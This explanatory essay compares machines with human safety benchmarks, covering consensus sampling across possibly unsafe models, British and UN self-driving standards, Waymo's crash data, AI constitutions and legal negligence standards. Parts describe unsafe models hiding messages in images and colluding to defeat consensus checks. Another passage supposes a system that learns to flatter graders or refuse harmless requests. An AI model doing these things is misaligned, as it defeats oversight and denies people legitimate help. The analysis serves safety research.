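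Like other human baselines, the remedy rules out good ideas that people wouldn't have had. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader argued that people can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when it depends on steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues partly accept this and expect their approach to give decent superhuman performance, but not the best possible.

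### Letting several models check one another

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that developers can already run, which also compares several models. Some of the models may be unsafe, and the developers don't need to know which. The paper mainly addresses harms that inspection can't reveal. For example, a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture that nobody can detect from the picture alone. But that model gives the picture a much higher probability than a safe model would, so comparing the probabilities exposes the unsafe model.

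The method needs to know how many models, s, it can assume are safe. In each round it picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it. It then accepts the output with a probability equal to

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the output) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it rejects the output, it tries again. After R rounds without success it abstains, which means that it returns nothing.

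Suppose two trading models give a panic trade a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, while a corrupted third model gives it 50%. With s set to 2, the average of the two lowest probabilities is 0.000001, and the average of all three is about 0.167. The method divides the first average by the second, so it accepts a proposed panic trade about six times in a million. Since a panic trade is proposed in about one round in six, the probability that a round produces one is 1 in 1,000,000, the same probability the other two models give it.

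Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unsafe outputs, the chance that their method returns one is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. Like the quantilizer's bound, this holds without a definition of harm, but the multiple is R instead of 1/q and the baseline is a group of models instead of people. If those models imitate people, the method can filter out a fault found in only one or two of them, but not one they all learned from the same traders. It also might not prevent the failure in Theorem 1, because several open-minded imitators may all give some weight to the same simple, inhuman plan.

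The chance of abstaining depends on how much the safe models overlap, meaning how much probability they give to the same outputs. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9 to the power of R. This bound is 35% after 10 rounds and takes 44 rounds to fall below 1%, at which point the limit on risk is 44 times the safe models' average. Language models that write long answers may overlap very little even if they are all harmless, because the same thing can be said in many ways. The method suits short answers better, such as a choice between buying and selling.

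In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the other two sources were the same image model, so they agreed completely, and the source that hid numbers gave a probability of zero to every picture but its own.

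A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), objects that the method abstains too often and that unsafe models can defeat it by colluding. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. It stores rejected outputs and, if every round fails, returns one of those that came closest to acceptance. In simulations, the share of answers from safe models rose from 12.56% to 77.42%.

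That comparison counts every abstention against the original method. The same results look different with abstentions in their own column.

| Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 12.6% | 11.7% | 75.8% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0% |

The new method is far more useful, but it returned an unsafe model's answer about twice as often. Such an answer isn't necessarily harmful, and the simulations didn't measure harm. The proven limit on the new method's risk includes an extra term, the chance that every round fails multiplied by the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible, but in its simulations the original method ran out of rounds about three-quarters of the time.

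The better method depends on what happens after the system abstains. Abstaining is much safer than giving a doubtful answer when a trader is available to handle the order, but it may be the most dangerous option when the system is controlling a car on a freeway.

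## What has happened where machines are held to a human benchmark?

A self-driving car on a freeway can't hand every difficult moment to a person, so regulators have to decide in advance whether it drives well enough, usually by comparing it with a human driver. Regulators' rules and hundreds of millions of miles of driving make self-driving cars the fullest test so far of a human benchmark for machines. Some developers of general-purpose AI assistants now also compare their models with people when describing how the models should behave.

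### Which human driver?

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement before the government can authorize any vehicle under the Act.

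Self-driving taxis could cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers and still increase the total number of injuries. Suppose human drivers cause one injury per million miles and the taxis cause 0.4. If the taxis drive 300 million miles but replace only 100 million miles of human driving, because many passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, they cause 120 injuries and prevent 100.

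British law already uses "careful and competent" as the benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). It is a normative standard, like the reasonable person in negligence law. The government considered other benchmarks, which the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, describes. Official law-reform bodies had proposed three possible standards:

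- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who answered the law reformers' consultation agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. The draft principles set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows.

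The department rejected the average driver as a benchmark because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted, and skilled drivers who don't always take care. Suppose such drivers cover 10% of miles and cause half of injury crashes. The remaining drivers then crash at about 56% of the average rate, so a machine that matched the average would crash 1.8 times as often as they do.

Some people wanted a standard higher than careful and competent, given what the technology can do. The department replied that nobody has defined such a standard. When it asked what driving to a higher standard would look like, many of the answers also described careful and competent driving. It also argued that a stricter British rule would delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. This argument is reasonable if the first vehicles really are safer than the people they replace, and the government can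 raise the standard later through a revision, which takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Crash rates vary between types of road, some police records are unreliable, and a vehicle has no collision record before it has driven. British trials are also too small to show whether a fleet meets such a target. If careful drivers cause one serious injury per 10 million miles, a fleet five times as dangerous would still have a 61% chance of causing none in a trial of 1 million miles.

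### From a standard to behaviors

In 2025 the department asked what careful and competent driving meant, and most respondents described what good drivers do. The department grouped the answers into five themes, added some concerns specific to automated vehicles, and wrote ten draft principles. The table groups the principles by subject.

| Subject | What the vehicle should do |
|---|---|
| Traffic rules | Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks (1) |
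| Control | Keep control at all times (2) |
| Hazards | Predict, detect and respond to hazards (3) |
| Conditions | Adapt to the road and the weather (4) |
| Other people | Behave predictably (5), and interact safely with all road users (7) and emergency services (8) |
| Overall safety | Improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group (6) |
| Limits and place | Drive itself only within its design limits (9), and take account of where it operates (10) |

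Officials can check most of these behaviors in simulation, on a track or in road trials before a vehicle carries passengers. British driving-test officials have already adapted their examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver more specifically, as someone good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

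The principles still leave much to judgment, such as how much room "safe margins" require beside a cyclist on a wet road. The department assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. But a vehicle might signal, yield and brake correctly in every test and still have a rare sensor fault with no human equivalent.

Principle 10 comes closest to the choice of a base distribution. Under it, any human comparison or human-derived data used in an assessment should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules." The baseline describes how people drive, but only after someone has decided which driving should count. As with the filtered workplace records, this filter can remove too much. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a fallen branch breaks a rule but may be driving carefully. If the data exclude such acts,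 a vehicle has no example to copy when it meets a fallen branch.

Designers would face this problem if they built a benchmark directly from recordings. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes finding a realistic baseline of human driving ability with a model trained on large amounts of real driving, because existing models of a careful driver follow fixed rules and handle encounters with only one to three other road users. To satisfy Principle 10, the model's designers would first have to decide whose driving to include.

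The consultation ran from June 17 to September 9, 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft as a sensible foundation for regulation. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) describes a gap that the Institute of the Motor Industry found. The draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. This is easy to overlook when the benchmark is a human driver, who has no sensors to recalibrate after a windshield replacement.

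In a parliamentary debate on the rules on November 25, a minister confirmed that regulators would continue to monitor vehicles once they were on the road. Lightwood (2026) told members in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government plans to put the final principles to Parliament in 2027, so officials have not yet authorized or refused a vehicle under the new standard.

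### The UN regulation

The United Nations has drafted a regulation with almost the same benchmark, requiring an automated driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver." The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the text on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it isn't in force yet. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30, the regulation becomes binding on participating countries only if at most one-fifth of them object within six months, and any country that objects is exempt.

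UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers would need an audited safety management system, evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, a device that records safety data, and continuous monitoring after the vehicle goes into service. These duties apply to the company as well as the driving, which partly makes up for the limits of comparing the vehicle with a human driver.

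The regulation does not specify how a manufacturer should show that its system matches a careful person. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance on this, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain how they applied the benchmark, and could use either a list of behaviors, as in Britain, or a reference driver.

A reference driver is a mathematical model of a careful person. It might specify how quickly that person notices a car cutting in and how hard they brake. If the model avoids a simulated crash, the automated system should avoid it too. Such models are hard to get right. When researchers tested two of them on near-crashes that human drivers had escaped, one model crashed in three cases, while the other generally braked much earlier than the people had. A manufacturer that relied on the first model could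 excuse crashes that real drivers had avoided.

A UN rule for automated lane-keeping systems uses numbers for the situations regulators could list and a human benchmark for the rest. According to the copy in Lexploria, a legal database, a car traveling at 60 kilometers per hour must stay at least 26.7 meters, or 1.6 seconds, behind the vehicle in front. In conditions that the specific rules don't cover, the system must limit the danger at least as well as a competent and careful driver could.

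### Waymo's crash rate and the closed freeway

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has done much more driving than any British trial. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

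Waymo did this analysis itself, but insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Department for Transport cites research covering an earlier 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general. Waymo supplied data for that research too, but the claims come from people seeking compensation, so they depend less on how the company classifies its crashes.

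Chance can't explain a difference of this size. If comparable drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about 194. The same mileage is much less informative about deaths. If human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would average 2.7 fatal crashes over this distance, with a 7% chance of none.

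The figure also doesn't establish that the cars meet the British standard, because the comparison group includes careless drivers. If careful and competent drivers crash half as often as that group, Waymo's cars have 64% fewer injury crashes than careful and competent drivers. If they crash a fifth as often, Waymo's cars have 10% fewer, and if they crash a tenth as often, Waymo's cars have 80% more. There is no agreed crash rate for careful and competent drivers, partly because people don't agree on which drivers qualify.

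On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

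Because nobody was hurt, these incidents add nothing to the injury crash rate. Even a fault that does cause injuries may hardly affect the average if it arises only in unusual situations. Suppose a fleet meets a police roadblock once per million miles, mishandles every one, and injures someone in one of every 100 encounters. Over 270 million miles, it would mishandle 270 roadblocks and injure someone about three times. Without those three cases, its injury crashes would fall from 194 to 191, and its advantage over human drivers would rise from 82% to 82.3%.

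A person who drove around police cars blocking a freeway would be in serious trouble, however few crashes they had been in. Road workers in a closure stand where they do because they expect drivers to stay out. Driving into a closure is the kind of unfamiliar error that worries Rane. Cars with the same software can also repeat one another's mistakes, whereas one motorist's confusion about a closure usually doesn't spread to other drivers.

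Both kinds of incident would be failures under the British principles, even if no one was hurt. Driving into a construction closure goes against Principle 1, which covers temporary restrictions, and trying to get past the patrol cars goes against Principle 8, which requires vehicles to respond safely to instructions from emergency services and other officials. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also includes interaction with emergency services among its criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services.

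California's ban could still lead to more deaths and injuries if passengers drive themselves instead and Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is as large on freeways as it is on average. But an average over all roads doesn't measure the advantage on freeways, where cars travel faster and meet different hazards. By banning the cars only from freeways, California dealt with the bad conduct where it had occurred and kept most of the benefit of the low crash rate.

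### How safe does the public want the cars to be?

The British government commissioned research on how people understand "careful and competent." The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants heard from experts, looked at road-safety statistics and discussed how a vehicle should behave in different situations.

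The share of those surveyed who considered careful and competent driving a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterward. The share who agreed that it could apply to both people and machines rose from about 55% to 89%. The sample was small and didn't represent the whole country. The organizers had also shown participants a graph that placed careful and competent drivers well above average ones. Many participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood this difference, so the rise partly reflects how the organizers explained it.

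Participants also disagreed about how good a careful and competent driver is. One thought that half of all drivers qualified, while others wanted vehicles to outperform the top 5%. The researchers recommended that the official criteria equate the benchmark with the very best drivers, but the consultation describes it only as higher than the average. A driver only somewhat better than average could meet that standard, so the public's support for a very high one is weak evidence that people would accept what the government proposed.

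Participants given descriptions of road incidents often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. Mock jurors were similarly harsh on the therapist whose patient became violent. If the public judges real crashes this way, people could think a vehicle failed the official standard whenever someone gets hurt, even if it met that standard.

The workshops also revealed a conflict between following the rules and driving as people expect. Some rural drivers worried that vehicles rigidly obeying the Highway Code would frustrate other motorists and provoke them into taking risks, while rural non-drivers wanted the vehicles to follow the code very closely. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification, 16 chose real-world results, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

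Surveys suggest that many people want machines to be considerably safer than a good driver. DG Cities, a consultancy that also worked on the workshops, asked people in the UK whether they would use an automated vehicle at different levels of safety, and reported the results in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*.

| Compared with a competent and careful driver | Share willing to use the vehicle |
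|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

The government's proposed minimum corresponds to the second row. These answers are about riding in a vehicle, though, and someone who would never ride in one might still be happy for others to. People may also answer differently once driverless taxis are common.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) used a different design in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asking 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Each person judged scenarios with either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, so nobody had to say outright that machines should be safer. The researchers compared the levels of risk that the two groups accepted equally often and estimated that self-driving vehicles would need to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable.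 For half of the respondents to accept the risk, it would have to be about one-hundredth of the existing risk from traffic.

An 82% reduction makes a car about 5.6 times as safe. If injury crashes are a fair guide to overall risk, Waymo's cars would meet the first of these thresholds but fall far short of the second.

People's opinions of their own driving may partly explain why they demand such safe self-driving cars. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan reported three studies with 4,566 participants and attributed the high demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who thinks they are three times as safe as the average driver will consider a car that is only twice as safe to be a step backward. These people can't all be right about their driving, but a regulator's promise that a car is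 "safer than the average driver" will still fail to impress many of them.

### Assistants and good professionals

A general-purpose assistant might write software and answer medical questions, so no single measure of its performance is equivalent to a crash rate. Its developers also can't list every situation it will meet. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, therefore relies heavily on judgment and often compares Claude with a person.

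One test is to ask what a "highly ethical, conscientious, and effective professional" would do in Claude's position, and then adjust for how Claude differs from a person. This is a normative standard, because many real professionals are neither conscientious nor effective. The constitution's examples of good conduct include doing careful work even if nobody will check it. Such a professional would be in the minority among the maintenance workers who usually skipped their checks.

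The adjustments resemble the way negligence law takes a person's circumstances into account. Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or stop to consult a colleague, and some users try to deceive it. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices, so one error of judgment can occur in thousands of conversations, while a professional's error would usually affect only their own clients.

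The constitution sets a higher standard of honesty than most people set for themselves. It says Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. A baseline taken from the opinions of Tobia's participants would allow some lies that Anthropic's standard forbids.

The constitution also sets a "very strong default toward acting in conventional, expected ways." Claude may reach unusual conclusions in a discussion, but should be very reluctant to act on them. This resembles a quantilizer's cap, because a persuasive argument for a drastic act doesn't make the act permissible. But nobody calculates a probability or sets a value of q. Claude has to judge what is conventional, and errors would weaken the protection.

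The constitution connects conventional behavior to basic values that most people share, such as opposition to lying and exploitation. What people value can differ from what they do. For example, many people who condemn lying still lie. A default based on shared values can therefore rule out some common wrongs that an AI would copy if it imitated human behavior.

Claude's constitution can require Claude to act differently from an exemplary human professional. Suppose Claude is processing a company's accounts and finds what looks like fraud. An exemplary human accountant might, as a last resort, report it to the authorities without permission. Under the constitution, Claude should raise its concerns or decline to continue, and unauthorized whistleblowing is all but ruled out for now. Anthropic's reasons include Claude's limited information and the possibility that someone has planted false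 evidence. This restriction means that some real frauds will continue.

OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, relies less on comparisons with people. Its first version, in May 2024, suggested thinking of the assistant as "a talented, high-integrity employee," which is also a normative standard. Since 2025 it has centered on a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users to resolve conflicts between them. That ranking doesn't depend on how human employees usually behave.

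| Benchmark | Type |
|---|---|
| The average driver | Descriptive |
| Comparable drivers in Waymo's analysis | Descriptive |
| Careful and competent drivers | Normative |
| Data from drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding | Descriptive, after a normative filter |
| A conscientious professional or high-integrity employee | Normative |
| Conventional, expected behavior | Partly descriptive, but tied to widely shared values |

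An examiner can sit in a car and watch how it approaches a crossing, and anyone can compare its behavior with the Highway Code. An AI assistant usually has to work out for itself what a good professional would do, often in a role no person has had. It could draw on what experienced accountants would do about the suspicious accounts, but nobody has advised a million strangers at once without being able to check who they are.

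## Is "no worse than typical people" enough for a highly capable agent?

Expecting an AI to behave no worse than typical people holds it to roughly the same standard many people set for themselves. Schwitzgebel (2018) argues in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* that most people try to be about as good as their peers, which he considers somewhat bad but not terrible. If he is right, typical conduct is a low standard even without considering what a more capable agent could do.

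### Aiming for the middle

Some of the evidence comes from Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, which was losing about a ton of petrified wood a month, mostly to casual visitors. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues put different signs at the start of paths. When a sign asked visitors not to take wood, 1.7% took some, compared with 8% when a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood. Schwitzgebel points out that the other 92% may have been following a fixed rule against theft, and that researchers have questioned some similar studies, so the claim about most people remains a conjecture.

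Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust also surveyed professors in five US states. Among ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as the 38% of everyone surveyed. An ethicist who decides that eating meat is wrong may think less of everyone, including himself, but keep eating it because his colleagues do.

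If people take their standards from those around them, an AI held to typical conduct could change what is typical. In an office where AI agents do most of the work, a new employee will learn what is normal largely from them. A limit defined only by what others do can't stop the whole group's conduct from getting worse.

Schwitzgebel's case against mediocrity mainly describes how our peers behave. They neglect promises, favor good-looking people where looks shouldn't matter, and support institutions that deny others necessary health care. An insurance adjuster who refuses a claim on flimsy grounds, betting that the patient won't sue, acts wrongly even if most adjusters would do the same. A claims system that refused such claims as often as typical adjusters do would be no worse than they are, but its refusals would be just as wrong.

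### Which excuses could an AI use?

Schwitzgebel argues that there is plenty of room between mediocrity and sainthood, since most people could be more reliable and less grumpy without giving up anything they live for. This undercuts the common excuse that morality is too demanding, and the excuse is weaker still for an AI. An adjuster who reads every file twice may get home too late to see her children. Unless software has interests of its own, the only cost of having it do the same is extra electricity, which the company and its customers pay for. The Hand formula already accounts for that cost. If a second reading costs 2 cents and prevents 10 cents of expected harm, the company should pay for it.

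People also appeal to fairness, arguing that they shouldn't be blamed for shirking now and then if all their colleagues do. Schwitzgebel answers that some standards don't depend on what others do, and that being typical at most reduces blame. This excuse is even weaker for an AI, because designers can limit what it does without blaming it for anything. Its manufacturer can more reasonably object that the law shouldn't treat a machine more harshly than the people it competes with.

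Another excuse, which Schwitzgebel calls the Happy Coincidence Defense, is that what a person wants to do also happens to be best for everyone else. His example is a professor who decides that traveling often to conferences makes him a better father. A developer may be right that a quick release is best for both its profits and public safety, but the coincidence is a reason to check.

The best excuse for an AI to aim no higher than typical human conduct is that trying to be better would make it worse. Schwitzgebel would accept this excuse from a homeless mother who has barely kept her family together through a winter, but not from most people. For an AI, this kind of backfiring is a real possibility, and the case for quantilization depends on it. A system trained to score ever higher on a test of good conduct might learn to flatter the graders or refuse harmless requests. That is a reason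 to limit how hard the system optimizes, but it doesn't justify imitating typical people, because designers could have the system imitate unusually conscientious people under the same limit.

Schwitzgebel also objects to the way people trade one duty against another, so that an afternoon of volunteering seems to make up for insulting a cashier. Few people would openly defend this trade, but a limit on an AI's overall rate of harm permits it. The fleet of cars, for example, kept its safety advantage while mishandling every police roadblock.

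### One error in 100,000 decisions

Suppose an insurance adjuster makes 50 decisions a day, or 12,500 a year, and one in 100,000 is careless. She makes one careless decision in eight years, which is an excellent record. If a system with the same error rate makes 100 million decisions a day, 1,000 of them are careless.

This comparison makes the system look worse than it is, because the system does the daily work of 2 million adjusters, who together would also make 1,000 careless decisions a day. Replacing them does not increase the total harm unless the system also makes decisions that nobody would otherwise have made, as when driverless taxis attract people who would have taken a train.

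Scale changes how much care is reasonable. If each careless decision costs a customer $1,000, one adjuster causes an expected loss of $125 a year. Training that halves her error rate saves $62.50 a year, so under the Hand formula her employer can reasonably skip it if it costs $200. The system has the same error rate, but over the same 250 working days it causes losses of $250 million. A software fix that costs $10 million and halves the error rate saves $125 million in its first year, so the developer would be negligent to skip it.

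The developer also knows much more about the errors than an adjuster who makes one mistake in eight years and has no pattern to find. The developer can expect about 1,000 errors tomorrow and can search its logs for what they have in common.

### When every copy fails together

Suppose a million people do the same job and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious failure each day. If their failures are independent, about 100 people fail each day, and the number almost always stays between 70 and 130. If a million copies of one system replace them, and all share a flaw that an unusual event triggers on one day in 10,000, the average is still 100 failures a day. But there are no failures on nearly every day, and about once in 27 years all million copies fail at once.

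Real systems would usually fall somewhere between these extremes. For n workers who each fail with probability p, and whose failures have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the daily total is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day strays from the average, is the square root of this.

| Correlation between failures (ρ) | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
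|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any pair of workers, makes the daily total 100 times as variable.

The expected harm is the same in every row if the harms simply add up, but often they don't. A hospital can treat one patient who received the wrong dose, but a million wrong doses on one morning would overwhelm the country's hospitals. Similarly, a company that can compensate 100 people a day for decades might be unable to pay a million at once, so the threat of lawsuits is a weaker deterrent against the worst case.

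Correlation also makes a comparison with people misleading. In a trial of 1,000 days, the million people would have about 100,000 failures. The million copies would have a 90% chance of having none, in which case anyone comparing the two records would conclude that the copies were far safer.

Quantilization doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier example of five large sales that set off a panic, one system that quantilized each decision separately could make the panic 100,000 times as likely. Five copies of a 0.1-quantilizer that each make one sale at the same moment could do the same.

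People fail together too. Most of the maintenance workers skipped the same check, and human traders have panicked together many times. Identical software also has an advantage, because one repair can fix every copy, while 2 million adjusters would each have to learn to avoid the mistake. Developers can reduce the danger by giving a new version to 1,000 users before a million, but this only catches flaws that appear early. A flaw triggered only by a rare event will probably still be there when everyone has the new version.

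### Attempts that succeed

The proof of quantilization's bound assumes that each action does a fixed, unknown amount of harm, but the harm often depends on who performs the action. Suppose that once in 1,000 tasks, an office worker who needs a file tries to break into a locked computer system. Office workers succeed only once in 10,000 attempts, and a success does $10 million of damage, so the expected harm is $1 per task.

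An AI that imitates the workers perfectly makes the same number of attempts. If half of its attempts succeed, the expected harm is $5,000 per task. A 0.1-quantilizer could make ten times as many attempts, which would raise the expected harm to $50,000. In general, if an action does up to k times as much harm when the AI performs it (here k is 5,000), the limit on expected harm rises from 1/q to k/q times the human figure.

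The original bound still holds if its right-hand side means the harm the AI would do by sampling from the base distribution, but nobody has measured that harm. The human baseline was attractive because society has survived ordinary human conduct, and that experience covers only what happens when people do these things.

AI models have arguably already surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). In April 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser.

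How often people do something depends on their abilities as well as their scruples. Few people try to corner a market, partly because few have the money. People also attempt many things that would be dangerous if they worked, such as guessing a colleague's password, because they don't expect much to come of it. A record of how often people do something therefore doesn't show how often they would do it if they could succeed.

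Designers could respond by defining actions by their results. Workers gain unauthorized access only once in 10 million tasks, so a 0.1-quantilizer over results could do so at most once in a million, however good it was at breaking in. But the system would have to predict its own effects accurately, and it could not produce good results that no person has ever achieved.

The law can adjust for high capability more easily than a baseline of typical human behavior can, because jurors can take a defendant's exceptional skill or knowledge into account. An agent that knows its break-in will work has a stronger reason not to try than a clerk who is guessing.

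### Comparing machines with everyone

Legal scholars have proposed several standards that require more of AI than typical human performance. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) argues that comparing AI with reasonable people sets too low a bar, because AI can and should do better at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI is often impossible, because too few similar systems exist. Diamantis would therefore pool the two groups and find an AI negligent if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all humans and AI systems engaged in the same conduct.

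Suppose human drivers cause h injuries per million miles, AI drivers cause m on average, and AI drives a share x of all miles. The pooled rate is

(1 − x)h + xm.

If h is 4 and m is 1, the standard tightens as AI takes over the roads.

| Share of miles driven by AI | Pooled injuries per million miles | Is a small fleet with a rate of 2 negligent? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | No |
| 50% | 2.5 | No |
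| 90% | 1.3 | Yes |

Diamantis counts this tightening as an advantage, along with an incentive for firms to release every system that makes people safer overall, and no others. The incentive works well at first, when a new system mostly replaces human drivers. It works less well in the last row, where the small fleet is now negligent even though it still prevents two injuries for every million human miles it replaces.

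The standard doesn't always tighten. An actor's rate is above the pooled rate exactly when it is above the average of everyone else in the pool. If one company runs every self-driving car, every other driver is human, so the company only has to match the human average, no matter how many miles its cars drive.

The pooled rate also depends on which people stop driving. Suppose careful people, who cause 2 injuries per million miles, and careless people, who cause 6, each drive half of all miles. The pooled rate becomes 3.5 if AI with a rate of 1 replaces the careful drivers, and 1.5 if it replaces the careless ones. Another fleet with a rate of 2 is reasonable in the first case and negligent in the second, although its cars behave identically in both.

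Once nearly all drivers are machines, the standard may become too strict. If two equally large fleets cause 0.010 and 0.011 injuries per million miles, the second is negligent even if closing the gap would cost billions. Under the Hand formula it would not be negligent, because closing the gap would cost more than the harm it prevented.

Ramakrishnan raises a further problem for any standard based on average error rates. If almost every competent doctor uses the same model to diagnose an illness, the doctors' error rate is largely the model's error rate. The model would then appear no worse than the doctors, however many patients it misdiagnosed.

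The pooled standard also changes who gets compensated. In *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI* (Corporate Crime Reporter, 2024), an interview about an earlier draft, Diamantis accepted that a company would owe nothing if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided the system caused fewer accidents than the baseline. A company whose system was above the baseline would pay for the accidents it caused. With a baseline of 3.7 injuries per million miles and damages of $100,000 per injury, a fleet with a rate of 3.6 would pay nothing, and one with a rate of 3.8 would pay $380,000 per million miles. This gives a company a strong reason to get below the baseline but little reason to improve much further until its rivals do.

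A past injury rate also doesn't reflect the risk that copies of an agent will fail together. If the copies share an undiscovered flaw, the fleet could stay below the pooled rate for years and then exceed it in one afternoon.

### The reasonable computer

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) starts from the manufacturer's complaint about unfairness. Abbott argues that under American law, a supplier is probably strictly liable for injuries its autonomous machine causes, while a person who causes the same injury is liable only for negligence. This difference can discourage a safer technology. Suppose human drivers cause 4 injuries per million miles, half of them negligently, and each injury costs $100,000. The drivers owe $200,000. The supplier of a machine that causes 2.5 injuries over the same distance owes $250,000 under strict liability, even though the machine is safer.

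Abbott would let suppliers avoid strict liability if they can show that their machine is safer than a reasonable person. A court would then judge the machine's actions as it would a person's, instead of looking for a defect in its design. The comparison with a reasonable person only determines which liability rule applies.

Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would judge people against machines. A driver going 40 miles per hour might be unable to stop in time for a child who runs into the road 150 feet ahead. If the same car under automatic control would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have done better. The rule wouldn't apply if no suitable machine was available or if it was too expensive, so nobody would have to buy a $1 million car to avoid being negligent.

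This seems harsh, but Abbott points out that negligence law already requires more of some people than they can do. Courts held Menlove to ordinary prudence and, in a 1919 Minnesota case, held a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing to the ordinary standard after he ran over a boy. When machines outperform everyone, even good drivers will be unable to meet the standard. People can still choose to drive, but they will have to pay for their accidents.

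Abbott also considers judging human drivers by whether a reasonable person would have let the machine drive. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times as safe as a person overall but only half as safe on ice, and a careful human driver crashes on black ice. If the court looks at the overall record, she should have used the machine. If it asks what the machine would have done on that ice, she probably isn't liable, because the machine would probably have crashed too. Abbott prefers the second approach, which accounts for situations where a machine is dangerous despite a good overall record.

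Machines would eventually face the same standard, so a court could compare a self-driving Audi with a self-driving Volvo. Abbott leaves open whether the reasonable computer should be the customary, the average or the safest one. If most cars stop in 110 feet, the best stops in 90, and a child is 100 feet away, only the safest-computer standard makes the ordinary car negligent. A customary standard would let a whole industry delay adopting safety technology, as the tug owners did with radios.

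Chagal-Feferkorn is also concerned about inconsistent rules, since a doctor and an algorithm can give a patient the same wrong diagnosis. Chagal-Feferkorn's proposed "reasonable algorithm" standard is meant to promote safety and compensation without discouraging useful technology. For a diagnostic program, it might be stricter than the human standard about overlooking a published study, which software can find in a second, but more lenient about missing the fear in a patient's voice. That leniency doesn't help the patient, though, and if the developer knew that the program couldn't detect fear, it could have told hospitals to have a nurse ask about it.

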